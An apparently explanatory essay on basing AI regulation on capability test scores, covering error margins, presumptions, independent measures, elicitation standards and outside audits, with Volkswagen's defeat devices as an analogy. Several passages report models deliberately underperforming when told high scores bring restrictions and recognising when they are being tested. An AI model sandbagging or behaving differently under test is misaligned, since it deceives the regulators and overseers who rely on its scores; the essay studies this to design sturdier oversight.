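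The Volkswagen case shows that a false test result can go undetected for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in certain diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, beginning with the 2009 model year, and the agency did not issue its first notice of violation until September 2015. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

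### Three explanations for a low score

Suppose a model scores 45 per cent on our test, well below the threshold. The score may be low because of weak elicitation, meaning the tester did not try hard enough to draw out the model's ability, as with the harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. In that case the model still has the ability, and someone with a better harness can use it.

The developer may also have removed the ability, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If the ability is gone, the low score is correct and the law has achieved its purpose. A regulator should want companies to do this, and a rule that treated every surprisingly low score as fraud would discourage them. But if the model is open-weight, the ability has to stay gone even after other people train the model further.

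A model that deliberately underperforms has an ability but does not show it in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

A hidden test does not prevent weak elicitation, because a model run in a poor harness will still score too low. It also does not prevent deliberate underperformance, because a model can recognise a test even when the questions are secret. Volkswagen's software only had to detect that a test was taking place. According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about its environment during the tests.

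Keeping the test questions secret is most useful for checking a claim that a developer has removed an ability from its model. If the developer has seen the questions, a low score might mean only that the model can no longer answer those particular ones. A low score on unseen questions covering many kinds of software is better evidence that the whole ability is gone, provided the tester has ruled out the other two explanations.

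### A margin around the threshold

The simplest way to allow for luck is to move the score at which the law applies. If the regulator wants to be confident that a model's true ability exceeds 60 per cent before regulating it, it can regulate only models that score 66 or higher. If it wants to be confident before exempting a model, it can exempt only those that score 54 or lower. The table gives the resulting errors on 200 questions.

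| Decision rule | Chance of covering a model with 57% ability | Chance of missing a model with 63% ability |
|---|---|---|
| Cover scores of 60% or more | 22% | 17% |
| Cover scores of 66% or more | Under 1% | 79% |
| Cover scores above 54% | 78% | Under 1% |

A margin therefore exchanges one error for the other, and the legislature has to decide which is worse. Let q be the probability that the model's true ability is above the threshold, H the harm from missing such a model, and C the cost of regulating one that should be exempt. The expected harm from exempting the model is qH, and the expected cost of covering it is (1 − q)C. The law should cover the model when:

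q > C ÷ (C + H)

If missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as regulating a harmless one, the law should cover any model with more than a 20 per cent chance of being above the threshold. With no other information, that means covering those that score above about 57 per cent on our test. People will disagree about the factor of four, but setting the cut-off at a score of 60 per cent also involves a judgement, that the two errors are equally bad.

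The regulator can reduce both errors by using the margin to decide which models need more testing. It could exempt a model that scored 54 or lower, cover one that scored 66 or more, and give the rest another 540 questions. A model whose ability is 50 or 70 per cent would need the second round only about one time in ten. The models at 57 and 63 per cent would usually need it, and having 740 answers in total cuts the chance of misclassifying either to about 5 per cent. Companies already do something similar. When developers compare a new model with older ones, the Frontier Model Forum advises them to consider whether a result close to a safety threshold calls for a deeper evaluation.

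This is inexpensive for models far from the threshold, but the tester must still keep 540 extra secret questions ready. A margin also doesn't protect against bias. It would have to be 37 points wide to cover the difference between Astra's two harnesses, and would then give the regulator almost no information. If companies aim for a score just below the threshold, they can aim just below the margin instead.

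### A presumption that the developer can challenge

The law could use a score to create a presumption, as the EU does with training compute. A model that reached 60 per cent would be covered unless its developer showed that the score was misleading, for instance because the automatic marking had accepted incomplete answers. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, which knows most about the model, and the regulator would have to examine only disputed results.

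The drawback is that the developer has to prove a negative, and its most natural evidence is another low score. A company that wants to escape the law has little reason to look for a better harness. Repeated tests also give a model more chances to score low by luck. A model with a true ability of 63 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of scoring below 60 on one test, but a 43 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three tests with fresh questions. The regulator should therefore combine all the results, including the first, rather than accept the lowest.

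Developers also challenge only errors that hurt them, and none will complain that its score is too low. If a high score creates a presumption that a model is covered, the regulator also needs the power to cover models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. Without that power, the procedure corrects only scores that are too high, and companies with large legal departments will benefit most.

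### Two independent measures

French payroll records revealed the false workforce figures because companies could not easily alter both. An AI regulator could likewise compare a test score with training compute, or with the score on a second test by a different team. If a model trained with a lot of compute scored surprisingly badly on the cyber test, the regulator would investigate before exempting it.

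Adding a second test can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose the regulator gives two separate 200-question tests and covers any model that scores at least 60 per cent on either. Compared with using one test, the chance of missing a model whose true score is 63 per cent falls from 17 to 3 per cent, but the chance of wrongly covering a model whose true score is 57 per cent rises from 22 to 39 per cent. If a model must pass both tests, the chance of wrongly covering the weaker model falls to 5 per cent, but the chance of missing the stronger one rises to 31 per cent. Combining the 400 questions into one test would do better overall, with about a 12 per cent chance of wrongly covering the weaker model and a 10 per cent chance of missing the stronger one.

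Using several measures helps only if they are likely to fail for different reasons. Two cyber tests run with the same poor harness will both give scores that are too low. Compute and test scores have different weaknesses, but compute is a poor guide to the capability of a small model trained on a larger one's outputs. When the measures conflict, someone has to judge which is right, which makes the outcome harder for a company to predict.

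Rules that combine several requirements can also have loopholes. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies companies that respond strategically to a regulator that has only a limited number of test results. It finds that companies can get around a requirement on a model's worst result across several groups by choosing between models at random. Suppose a safety rule requires at least 65 per cent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model achieves 90 per cent for the first group and 50 for the second, and another does the reverse. Neither complies, but a company that picked one at random for each question would average 70 per cent for both groups and so comply.

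The paper recommends choosing measures without this weakness, or adopting a stricter rule that also excludes such mixtures. Its mathematics assumes that each company acts alone and maximises its expected gain, which real companies may not do. Its guarantees apply only before the test, so an individual result can still be wrong.

### Required standards of elicitation

A law could require testers to use a harness at least as good as the one in the developer's own products, and set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum budget. It could also set rules for scoring attempts in which the model cheats, and require tests of a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, since a tester might otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version as well as the final one, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting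 up OpenAI's Codex harness.

Such a standard would address the largest error described in this section. If the law had required testers to retain the model's reasoning, Astra would have scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of effort. Everyone would also know in advance which procedure counted. This is fairer to companies and makes scores easier to compare.

The standard is hard to write because the best harness changes quickly. A detailed rule from early 2026 might have required the harness that made GPT-5.6 Sol look three times worse than it was. A vague duty to make "reasonable efforts" would last longer, but a company could satisfy it by spending heavily on tests that showed little creativity. Trying many settings is also expensive. The twelve Astra runs in the table cost about $360,000 in total.

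OpenAI investigated Sol's score because it seemed embarrassingly low. If the same score had kept the company out of a costly law, it would have had much less reason to investigate. A legislature could give developers a reason by letting the regulator reopen a case when anyone else gets a much higher score from the same model. It could add penalties if the developer had known about the method that produced the higher score. The developer would then bear some of the risk of a careless test, but would also face uncertainty long after release.

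### Testing by outsiders

An outside tester has less at stake than the developer in whether the law applies to a model. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the defeat-device software after independent analysis of the cars. A week after notifying Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices as part of its routine oversight. Outsiders could likewise compare an AI model's official results with its performance in ordinary use, where nothing marks the task as a test.

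The Forum recommends an appropriate separation between the teams that develop a model and the teams that assess it. This is easier to arrange than outside testing, and in-house testers know the model well. But both teams still work for the company that would have to meet the duties.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving outside auditors secure access to confidential information, including the model's internals and training records. To protect their independence, auditors should disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. The paper also calls for standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Results should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Under such a rule, a new harness that tripled a model's score would lead to a new test even if the model had not changed.

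The paper describes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An outside test can therefore catch careless elicitation now, but it can't guarantee that a developer has hidden nothing.

Outside testers also depend on developers for access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. But it notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A regulator that wanted to base legal duties on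 such a test would have to give the tester the right to access the model and to report the result to the regulator without the company's approval.
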